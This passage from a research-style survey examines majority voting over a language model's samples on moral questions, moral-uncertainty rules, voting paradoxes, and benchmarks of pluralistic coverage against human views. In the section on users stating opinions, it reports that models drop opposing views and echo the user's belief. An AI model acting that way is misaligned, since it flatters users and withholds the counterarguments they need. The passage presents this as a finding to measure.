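Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, considered a similar lottery while studying a different way to combine moral views. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Other researchers had proposed describing each person's preferences as a list of weights, averaging the lists, and having the car follow the average. Feffer and colleagues modelled a population split into a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group sharing the same preferences, and asked how often the minority's choice would prevail when the two groups disagreed.

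The minority gets less than its proportional share, even when everyone reports their preferences honestly. If each group's weights are an arrow of length 1, with an angle φ between the two arrows, the average of the arrows lies at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

tan ψ = α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)

and α is the minority's share of the population. The minority prevails in a fraction ψ ÷ φ of the disputed cases. When the arrows are at right angles, so that the groups agree on half of all cases, a minority of 30% prevails in 26% of disputes. At 150 degrees, where they agree on only a sixth of cases, the figure falls to 13%. The more the groups disagree, the further the minority falls below its share.

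Averaging preferences is gentler on the minority than counting votes. If these two groups voted on each case separately, the minority would win none of the disputes. Feffer and colleagues also found that when people misreport their preferences to gain influence, the majority wins every dispute whenever the outcome is stable. This finding does not apply to a model's samples, because they do not act strategically.

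If a randomly chosen person's preferences decide each dispute instead, the minority wins a share of disputes equal to its share of the population. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, ignores everyone except the person chosen, and may not suit very important decisions. These objections are weaker for advice that a user can reject than for a self-driving car that acts at once. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any rule for combining votes can settle conflicts of values without debate between the people who hold them.

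### Rules for deciding under moral uncertainty

Philosophers separately study how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes two simple rules that resemble votes. Under "My Favourite Theory", a person follows the theory they have the most confidence in. Under "My Favourite Option", they choose the act that is most likely to be permissible, adding up their confidence in every theory that permits it.

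My Favourite Theory resembles grouping the previous section's twenty answers by reason, which returned "tell him", and My Favourite Option resembles grouping them by verdict, which returned "lie to him". Moral theories, like answers, can be hard to sort into groups. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% confidence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Under My Favourite Theory, this person must act as an egoist, because each variant has only 9%.

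Both rules ignore how much is at stake. Suppose a 60% view holds that the merciful lie does a little good, worth +1 compared with telling the truth, and a 40% view holds that lying to a dying parent is a serious wrong, worth −10. A majority vote, My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option all select the lie. A third rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, weights each view's judgement by one's confidence in the view:

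0.6 × (+1) + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

The result is below zero, so the rule selects telling the truth. It would do so whenever confidence in the view that condemns the lie was above 1 in 11, or about 9%. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends this rule against both of the simpler ones.

The calculation assumes that the two views measure wrongness in the same units, and there is no agreed way to establish this. If one unit on the minority's scale is worth less than 0.15 of a unit on the majority's, the sum turns positive and the rule selects the lie. One proposal is to give both theories equal influence by making the gap between the best and worst option the same size for each. With only two options, this changes +1 and −10 to +1 and −1, so the sum becomes +0.2 and the rule gives the same answer as the majority vote.

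A decision method can also be too sensitive to stakes. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) examines the objection that improbable views with enormous stakes dominate every decision. For example, 1% confidence that the lie does 1,000 units of harm would outweigh 99% confidence that it does 1 unit of good. Majority voting avoids this problem, which is a point in its favour because a model can easily produce an occasional sample that describes a white lie as a catastrophe.

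Newberry and Ord propose a moral parliament to avoid both dangers. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a small group of delegates therefore has something to trade, so a majority cannot simply ignore it. Newberry and Ord suggest that the option with the most votes should in fact win, without the delegates knowing this, to avoid choosing an option with hardly any support.

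Changing the subject might be the compromise in the father's case. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Value on the 60% view | Value on the 40% view | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to him | +1 | −10 | −3.4 |
| Change the subject | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.28 |
| Tell him | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the bargaining failed, there would be a 60% chance of the lie and a 40% chance of the truth. The majority's delegates would value that lottery at 0.6, and the minority's delegates would value it at −6. Both sides do better by agreeing to change the subject, which is worth 0.8 to the majority and −0.5 to the minority. Maximising expected choiceworthiness also selects this compromise, but only because these numbers put both views on one scale, which the parliament does not require. If each view voted for its favourite option, the compromise would get no votes.

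Newberry and Ord give an example in which the rules lead to different choices. Kira, a diner, is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of animals such as pigs also matters but not that of clams, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. My Favourite Theory recommends the pork pie. My Favourite Option recommends linguine with clams, which two views with a combined 50% permit. Newberry and Ord think that the parliament, like expected choiceworthiness, would probably choose lentil curry, which few of the views rank first but none strongly opposes.

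The parliament can reach conflicting decisions when choices come one at a time, and specifying its rules fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a simpler idea for choices that can be divided. Someone giving to charity, for example, can split the money in proportion to their confidence in the theories behind each cause. The choice of whether to lie to a father can't be divided this way, but a written reply can give space to more than one view.

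None of these rules can use sample shares directly, because they start from a person's confidence in each theory, and a share of 60% measures only how often a model produces a view. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which applies the framework to AI systems, examines how the weight on each ethical theory should change with the situation, and counting samples does not answer that question. Some philosophers reject the whole approach and hold that what someone ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever that person believes about them. On their view, the number of samples behind a verdict doesn't affect what the user should do, and only the reasons in the answer matter.

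### Majorities that contradict each other

Even if sample shares were the right thing to count, the winner can depend on how the question divides the options. In the first set of twenty answers, nine advised the lie, seven advised changing the subject, and four advised telling the father, so the lie wins a three-way vote. But an adviser who favours telling him would presumably choose changing the subject over lying, to avoid a false statement. If so, changing the subject beats the lie by 11 to 9 in a direct comparison, and it beats telling him by 16 to 4.

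Sometimes no option wins every direct comparison. Newberry and Ord give the classic example, which also goes back to Condorcet. If a third of the voters rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting on these pairs one at a time would produce no consistent ranking, even though each voter has one.

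Majority votes on linked questions can produce a different contradiction. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) illustrates it with three experts who judge a claim about greenhouse gases, a conditional, and the conclusion that follows from the two. The same pattern can arise in twenty samples about the father.

| Samples | The truth would hurt him badly | If it would, a lie is permissible | A lie is permissible |
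|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (14 of 20) | Yes (13 of 20) | No (13 of 20) |

Each sample is consistent, but the majority answers form a contradiction that no sample contained: the truth would hurt him badly, a lie is permissible if it would, and a lie is not permissible. Taking the median or average of numerical estimates can also produce inconsistent results. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts each estimate output per worker, the number of workers and total output, and each expert's figures multiply correctly. The panel's median estimates of the first two imply a total of €2,756 billion, but its median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion.

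Dietrich and List distinguish voting on each issue separately from voting on whole sets of judgements. Choosing the majority answer from a model's samples is normally a vote on whole sets, and it returns an answer that one sample gave, so it does not create this contradiction within a reply. The contradiction can arise when someone asks the three questions in separate conversations and the system votes on each, or when a tester reports the majority verdict on every question as though the results were one moral outlook.

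Pooling can also hide real inconsistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models' moral choices fit any ranking. They asked each model which of two briefly described acts was worse, with each act violating one of seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The 21 possible pairs of principles appeared at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probabilities that each model assigned to the answers "1" and "2" instead of drawing samples.

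A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets if the model had to favour the higher-ranked violation at least half the time, but only 8 if it had to do so at least nine times in ten. A mixture of several rankings, which a model with a range of consistent moral outlooks would show, fitted only 13. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, the model Grok went from ranking violations of physical care as the worst of the seven kinds to ranking them as the second least bad.

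When the researchers averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, the choices looked more consistent. Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 separate sets. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its separate sets did.

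An invented example shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability that a model judges the first act worse than the second.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Second wording | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A, then B, then C |

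Both wordings produce a circle, and their average is a tidy ranking that the model never gave.

Wasson and colleagues averaged probabilities over different prompts, whereas a majority vote counts samples of one prompt, so their result does not show that voting creates coherence. They also had to switch reasoning off, and a model that deliberates might choose more consistently. The finding matters most to a tester who samples several wordings to catch rare views. Combining those samples is a good way to discover which views exist, but the majority of the combined set may be a position the model doesn't hold under any of the wordings, so the tester should count the answers to each wording separately.

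## Checking whether one answer already carries several views

Assistants often answer a moral question by describing several positions. If all twenty replies about the dying father do this, so does the reply that wins the vote, and defenders of voting can argue that it suppresses no views. Whether they are right depends on the format of the answers and on how much of the disagreement a typical answer contains.

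### The same vote on one word and on a full answer

Suppose each of the twenty samples gives the reasons for lying, for changing the subject and for telling the truth, then ends with a mild recommendation. As in the first invented set, nine recommend lying, seven recommend changing the subject and four recommend telling the truth. Coverage is the fraction of the views in a reference set that an answer expresses. Here the reference set is those three positions.

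| Format | Largest group | What the user reads | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word: "lie", "deflect" or "tell" | 9 of 20 | "Lie" | 1/3 |
| Full answer, grouped by the positions it discusses | 20 of 20 | The case for all three, then a recommendation | 3/3 |

The model's opinions are the same in both rows. With full answers, the user misses only that the recommendations differed. Grouping the full answers by recommendation would shrink the largest group to nine, but the user would still read all three cases. A test that counts forced verdicts can therefore greatly overstate how much a vote hides from a chatbot user.

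Real samples are likely to be a mixture. Let q be the share of balanced answers, which cover all three views, and suppose every other answer covers only one. The average coverage of a single sample is then

coverage = q + (1 − q)/3

The same formula applies after a vote, with q replaced by the chance that a balanced answer wins. The table shows the result for 25 samples if the system groups all the one-sided answers together.

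| Share of balanced answers | One sample | Vote over 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Voting gives users a wider range of views in the first row and a narrower one in the second. If the one-sided answers instead split into three groups by their advice, balanced answers could be the largest group even at 40%, and voting would then raise coverage in both rows.

Models seem more balanced when they answer a question than when they judge other answers to it. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions that divide people, including 100 "Am I the Asshole" posts on which human raters had split evenly. They tested five models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one role, the model answered the question and could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. In another, it judged two short arguments, one for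 each side, written by another copy of the same model, and could declare a tie. All five models took a side much more often when judging than when answering.

This result matters for systems like Universal Self-Consistency, which prompt a model to choose among its own samples. Those systems prompt for the most consistent answer rather than the most persuasive one, so the result may not apply to them. Still, a model that writes balanced answers will not necessarily choose a balanced one.

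The neutral answers also depended on neutrality being offered as an option. When Radharapu and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for open-ended replies without that option, it often picked a side. Someone writing to a chatbot about their father doesn't offer it either, so users may see neutral answers less often than the study did.

### Llama 2 before and after tuning

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) provides most of the defence of single answers. The study put 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, and drew five answers to each question from each version. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while most of the chat model's answers gave both sides, so tuning had increased Overton pluralism. The chat model's five answers to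 a question also took the same stance more often, which meant that tuning had reduced distributional pluralism.

A second experiment tested whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. It used 50 open-ended questions, many from forums such as Reddit, and compared each chat answer with five answers from the base model. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the chat answer already contained and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers that added new content were usually unhelpful. On this evidence, a largest-cluster share near 1 could be harmless, because each of the near-identical answers might contain most of the useful variety.

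Some of this narrowing appears as soon as a model adopts the style of an assistant, so training may not be needed for all of it. Lake and colleagues showed the base model three examples of assistant-style answers before each question, without changing the model. On the contested questions, the average word overlap between its samples rose from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the chat model.

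How far these findings apply to moral advice from current models is doubtful, for several reasons:

- Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the tuned version's answers to the contested questions averaged 412 words against the base model's 37. An answer eleven times as long has far more room for a second side, though *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training for wider coverage can also produce concise answers.
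- GPT-4 judged both coverage and helpfulness. It scored each base answer as a whole, so a good reason in a rambling reply could count as unhelpful content.
- A label of "both" records two sides. On the father's question, an answer could earn it by discussing the lie and the truth without ever mentioning that the user could change the subject.
- Many of the questions concern facts. Another study that used the same collection gives as an example whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

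Later models do not always mention a dispute, even about facts. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu gave four models 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, an open database. None of the models acknowledged the disputes reliably, and turning on reasoning hurt more than it helped.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

A label of "both" shows that an answer mentions two sides, but people on one of those sides may not recognise their view in it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked them. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political, and the other 45 concern values and everyday life, including whether children should look after their parents in old age and whether it is important to be honest. The 1,208 participants matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each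 took three questions, so about 60 people considered each one. For every question, a participant did three things:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They rated answers from eight models, from 1 to 5, on how fully each represented that view.
3. They voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

A program identifies separate views by grouping people who voted similarly. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and neutrality as 0, and compares two people only on the statements they both voted on. It tries many settings and keeps the one with the best silhouette score. Because the program never compares the wording of the statements, it avoids the problem of embeddings that place "tell him" close to "do not tell him". The groups also make sense to their members, who on average approved 85% of the statements from their own group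 and 49% of those from other groups.

A model's answer covers a view if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented":

coverage = number of views with an average rating of 4 or more ÷ number of views found

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The model scores below are adjusted for how hard each question was.

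| | Every view counts equally | Weighted by holders |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that covers one view (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the highest scorer | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Gemma 3-27B had the lowest unweighted score, 0.35. A typical answer covers more than twice as much as a reply that satisfies only one group, so the defence of single answers is partly right. But a typical answer still leaves out more than half of the views, and nearly a third appear in none of the eight models' answers.

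In the weighted column, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would outscore every model except DeepSeek V3. The models therefore often fail to represent the majority as well, so a view missing from an answer is not always a minority view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

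The two scores can differ, as they do on a question about gun control where the participants' votes produced six views. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position. An answer that covered only those two views would score 0.33 (2/6) without weights and 0.66 with each view weighted by its share of participants. OpenAI's o4-mini received those scores, and the other seven models covered none of the six views.

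On the death penalty, the difference is reversed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of nine views, for an unweighted score of 0.22, but its weighted score was only 0.03. With about 60 people per question, this means the two views had roughly one holder each. The unweighted score better fits a definition of defensible views that ignores popularity, but part of it can depend on one person's rating.

### Why a missing view can mean different things

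Lake and colleagues' results look much better than these, partly because the two studies use different standards. Suppose a reply about the divorce spends four paragraphs on sparing the father and one sentence on honesty. GPT-4 might well label it "both", but someone who believes the father deserves the truth might rate it 2 out of 5. OvertonBench is also slightly stricter than its own definition. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but they calculate coverage from the average rating. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.8, so the view counts as missing.

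A model may be right to omit some views. The theory behind the score concerns reasonable answers, but the program counts every group it finds in the votes, and nobody checks whether a group's position is defensible. On a question about gay conversion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only 2 of 13 views, but 82% of participants held those two. Covering all 13 would have raised its score but might have made the answer worse.

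The reference set can also omit views that deserve a place. If 2% of the population holds a view, a group of 60 people will include no one who holds it about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). The same calculation applies to samples from a model. As Wu and Bodhwani put it, a benchmark can measure coverage only of the views its collection method finds, so its creators should say who judged those views reasonable. A strict rule against all lying might appear in one country's reference set and not in another's. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that studies of Overton pluralism usually report how much a model covers without discussing which topics it leaves out. Two models that both score 0.40 may omit entirely different views.

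OvertonBench also provides little evidence about voting, because participants rated one answer from each model. A view missing from that answer might have appeared in the model's next sample. To find out what a vote removes, a tester could keep all the samples and compare the coverage of the winning answer, the coverage of all the samples together, and the full reference set. Suppose a panel of people holds six views about the father. The winning answer covers two of them, and the twenty samples together cover four. The user then misses four views, two because of the vote and two because no sample included them. For a fair comparison, the tester should also report the average coverage of a single sample.

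### Neutral answers and developers' rules

An answer can avoid taking sides and still leave most people unrepresented. It might say that the decision is personal, that every family is different, and that a counsellor could help. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with people's ratings of the political slant of models' answers from a separate study. On the seven models and 15 questions that the studies shared, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, and the researchers suggest there may be a trade-off between the two.

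The evidence for a trade-off is weak. It comes from only seven models, and without o4-mini, which had both the highest coverage and the most slanted answers, the correlation is close to zero. The result does support the more modest point that a tester can't use neutrality as a substitute for coverage. Gemma 3-27B seemed the most neutral of the seven but covered only 0.28 of the views on these questions.

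Coverage on political questions is also a poor guide to coverage on other questions. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score on the 15 political questions (0.22) and the highest on the other 45 (0.49). For advice about a family, the second score is probably more relevant.

Developers ask for something like both qualities in their published rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. An earlier edition had a section called "Assume an objective point of view", and according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, its core idea was "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". In its announcement, OpenAI said it wanted models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. The edition did not call for balance on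 every question, since its example answer to "Do Black lives matter?" was an unequivocal yes.

If every sample followed such a rule, a vote would remove few of the significant viewpoints. But "significant" seems to measure popularity more than defensibility. "Reliable sources" is also easier to apply to facts than to moral positions. A source can be reliable about how stress affects a dying patient without settling whether a son or daughter may lie. And a reply that says almost nothing satisfies the demand for no editorial stance but doesn't represent anyone's view.

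OpenAI's two models in OvertonBench, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, scored 0.40 and 0.39. Both models may still have followed the rule, because it covers only significant views, while the test counts every view identified. But the scores show that answers still need to be measured even when a model is subject to a rule of this kind.

Newer models had not clearly improved on coverage by late 2025. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's rating from what the person had written and how they had rated other models' answers. The predicted ratings put the original eight models in much the same order as the participants' actual ratings (rank correlation 0.88). The researchers used the same method to estimate coverage on the political questions, which was 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.36 for the older o4-mini.

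### When the user states an opinion

People who ask for moral advice often reveal what they already think, which can change the views the answer contains. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, using a method called PluralEval. They collected about 1,200 Reddit threads from three communities that discuss economics, politics and personal conduct. A program splits the comments into single opinions, groups matching ones and summarises each group. These summaries form the reference set, so its views come from what people chose to write, whereas OvertonBench recruits people and asks for their views.

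Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, and most of the views that disappeared opposed it. The stated belief also distorted the models' estimates of what other people think. In one check on "Am I the Asshole" threads, GPT-4.1 had to pick which of two opinions had received more votes. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief.

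However, PluralEval's prompts are for a set number of opinions, such as ten, in a single reply, so it does not measure ordinary advice. A reviewer objected that users normally receive one answer. Mundada and colleagues replied that some users ask for a range of opinions, but they left ordinary answers to future work. A model that can list ten opinions on request may mention only two of them when someone asks what to do. The absolute coverage figures are probably also too high, because the language model that judges whether a reply contains each opinion usually erred by accepting one that was related but different. Its judgments agreed with those of human raters on 80% of 100 pairs. This leniency matters less for the fall in coverage, because the same judge scored the replies with and without a stated belief.

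A vote can't correct this kind of loss. Every sample responds to the same prompt, so if the user's stated belief pushes them all in one direction, the majority answer will repeat it. A tester who pools answers from many users may also miss the loss. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent a wide range of views across a population while each person mostly gets their own view back. If half the users favour honesty and half favour mercy, the answers they receive could look balanced overall even though no user has read the opposing case.

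A tester can look for this by asking about the father in three ways: once with no opinion, once with "I feel he deserves the truth", and once with "I feel I should spare him". For each version, the tester records which positions the winning answer explains and how much space each gets. The version with no opinion needs careful wording. The original message, "May I lie to him about my divorce?", already suggests what the user hopes to hear, while "What should I tell him about my divorce?" reveals less of this.

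## Measuring what was lost against human moral judgments

To find a view that a model never expresses, a tester needs a reference set of views that people hold. The contents of that set depend on whom the tester asks and how they decide which views to include.

### Whom to ask

To compare a model's proportions with people's, a tester needs percentages from a random sample of a stated population. Such a sample is a poor way to find rare views, so the tester should also look for those directly. For the question about the dying father, a tester might survey 300 adults at random and then separately approach hospice chaplains, members of strict religious communities, and people who have faced the same choice. The people approached separately can add views to the list but should not count towards the percentages.

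An overall percentage can hide large errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall 50%, so its total variation distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. Dividing people into more groups reveals such errors but leaves fewer people in each, so the tester should also report the group sizes.

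People should write down their own view before they see anyone else's. If they choose from a prepared list, they can't give a view it omits, and a list written by a model will probably omit the same views as the model's answers. The tester then has to merge statements that express the same view, because duplicates distort the score. If honesty appears twice on a list of four views, an answer that mentions only honesty scores 2/4 instead of 1/3. Language models are unreliable at this merging. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates, found that leading models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a discussion contains and misread passages that concede a point to the other side.

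### Separating rare views from indefensible ones

Sorensen and colleagues suggest a second poll that asks whether each view is reasonable, with views below a minimum level of support removed. The poll's wording matters a great deal. Asking whether a careful, informed person could hold a view comes closer to measuring its defensibility than asking people whether they hold it, which measures its popularity.

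| View | Hold it | Think a careful person could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie, because the truth would only hurt him | 50% | 88% |
| Never lie, even to the dying | 3% | 74% |
| Hide it, because divorce disgraces the family | 18% | 31% |

Keeping only views held by at least 5% of people would remove the strict rule against lying but keep the appeal to family disgrace. Selecting instead the views that most people think a careful person could hold would keep the rule against lying and remove the appeal to family disgrace.

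The second question is still a poll, so the third view would pass easily in a town where nearly everyone thinks divorce is shameful. People's certainty does not settle the matter either. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) examined 135 everyday dilemmas and found that the majority was usually more certain when the minority was smaller than about 30%, while either side could be more certain near an even split. A tester who kept only confidently held views would therefore still tend to favour large majorities.

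*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, gives a philosophical reason not to treat a crowd's opinion as the correct answer. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so their judgments have to be combined. Different ways of combining them give different results, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. Yet of the 69 papers it reviewed on the moral competence of language models, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard such as crowd workers' answers, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

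Their alternative is to hold a model to the standards we apply to one another. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable ones. A panel could also apply the tests of reasons and consistency to a reference set. It would ask people who hold each view to give their best argument for it, then check whether they apply that argument consistently. If those who want to hide the divorce would advise a daughter to do so but not a son, that counts against the view, however many people share it. Panels will disagree about some cases, so the tester should publish the votes and report the results with and without the borderline views.

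### Coverage, validity and false balance

Coverage measures only what a model leaves out. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the share of the model's views that the reference supports. If H is the set of views in the reference and M is the set of views the model expresses, then

coverage = number of views in both M and H ÷ number of views in H

validity = number of views in both M and H ÷ number of views in M

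Suppose the reference set for the father's question again contains three views: lie, change the subject, and tell him.

| Answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Argues only for the lie | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| Explains all three views | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Explains all three, plus two that no one on the panel could defend | 3/3 | 3/5 |

A model that lists every position it can generate tends to score well on coverage. The last answer has higher coverage than the one-sided answer (1 versus 0.33) but lower validity (0.6 versus 1). This is false balance, and a tester who reported only coverage would rank the last answer equal to the second.

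Validity detects false balance only when the weak view is outside the reference set. An answer can get perfect scores on both measures while giving a barely defensible position as much space as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an answer could state how much support each view has, but they noted in 2024 that models were poor at this. A tester can also ask readers to judge whether each view gets the space its arguments deserve.

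The tester must also decide whether to score one answer or many. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models, and counted a topic as covered if it appeared in at least one of a model's reviews. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a series of different personas, it covered 98% of the topics that people raised. If a moral question were scored this way, a view that appeared in one sample out of a thousand would count as fully covered, though a majority vote would almost never return it.

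Even people do not score 1 on such tests. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how well one group of people covers the responses of another group of the same size. One task was to think of unusual uses for an object such as a rope. They embedded all the responses and counted a person's idea as covered if a response from the other group, or from a model, was close enough to it.

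| Source of the responses | Coverage | Share within the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Five small and medium-sized open models, temperature 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| The same models, temperature 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| A second group of people | 0.89 | 0.90 |

A tester should therefore compare a model's coverage on this task with about 0.89, not with 1. The higher temperature more than doubled coverage and lowered validity only slightly, but the responses were ideas about ropes, where an odd suggestion does no harm. The last column also shows that one in ten human responses fell outside the reference range set by the first group, so a response outside that range is not necessarily bad. On a moral question, someone should read each unmatched view before counting it against the model, and add it to the reference set if it is defensible.

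### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole". They collected posts from the second half of 2024, and after rewriting and filtering them had 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgment contained a verdict and the commenter's reasons. They put each dilemma to a model once for every human judgment, so 32 judgments meant 32 samples, and calculated

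gap = |share of people who judged the act acceptable − share of samples that did|

With only two possible verdicts, this gap equals the total variation distance. The best single models, which came from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25, and Claude models followed with 0.28. A panel that drew its verdicts from all the models did slightly better, at 0.22. All of them gave verdicts close to people's when people agreed. When people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the panel.

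The average of 0.25 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Because the dilemmas are spread almost equally over five levels of human agreement, we can estimate how two simple systems would have scored. One always gives the verdict that most people gave, and the other splits its answers evenly on every dilemma.

| Size of the human majority | Gap if the system always gives the majority verdict | Gap if it always splits evenly |
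|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both simple systems average 0.25, the same as the best single models, so the average is a poor guide to how a model handles disagreement. The pattern across the rows is much more informative. Like the system that follows the majority, the real models did well when people agreed and badly when they did not, and Russo and colleagues report that on the most divided dilemmas even the best models often settled on a single verdict. But the real models' gap of 0.34 is smaller than the majority system's 0.45, which suggests that their samples still contained some of the disagreement, which a vote would remove. For example, if people split 50/50 and a model's samples split 84/16, the gap is 0.34, and a vote over many samples would raise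 it to 0.50.

Chance accounts for part of any such gap. Even if a model had exactly the same tendencies as the commenters, 32 samples and 32 human judgments would differ by about 0.08 on average.

The models' reasons were less varied than their verdicts. Russo and colleagues used a program to extract the values mentioned in each explanation, and five human reviewers helped to reduce 3,783 expressions to 60 values. The ten values that models cited most made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for the ten that people cited most. Nine values appear on both lists, so models mostly cited the same leading values as people but gave the rest much less attention. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

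These percentages exaggerate the difference a reader would notice on any one question. Within a single dilemma, the variety of values averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people, on a scale where 0 means that every explanation cites the same value. The prompt asked models for a concise explanation, which may have led them to leave out lesser considerations. The result also depends on how finely the list divides values, since it counts "welfare" and "well-being" separately. Still, all these explanations were sampled without majority voting, so voting did not cause the models' narrower range of values.

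### How far the Reddit comparison can be trusted

The main figures are the same in the paper's first version, from 2025, and the version published at a conference in 2026, but some details differ. In the first version, Russo and colleagues say that 63% of comments sided with the person who posted and 27% blamed them. The published version swaps these percentages. They don't add up to 100% in either version, although the data set keeps only these two verdicts. The gap treats both verdicts alike, so a swapped label in the text would not change it. An appendix to the published version also lists two single models slightly below 0.25, with OpenAI's o1 at 0.23, so the panel beats the best single model by only 0.01.

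The people in the comparison chose to comment on an English-language forum, and Russo and colleagues acknowledge that these commenters' norms are probably Western. They can also read earlier replies before writing their own. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* reports that people's verdicts on such dilemmas depend partly on how others are divided and how certain each side is, so 32 comments may contain fewer than 32 independent judgments.

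The data also leave out the replies most relevant to moral disagreement. The forum lets commenters say that nobody was in the wrong, that everybody was, or that they need more information, but the researchers dropped these replies, which made up only 1.4% of the total. The models had no such options, so the comparison includes no judgments that both people in a conflict acted defensibly. Nobody checked whether the remaining comments were defensible. The study therefore measures how closely models match one population's proportions (distributional pluralism), not how many defensible views they cover.

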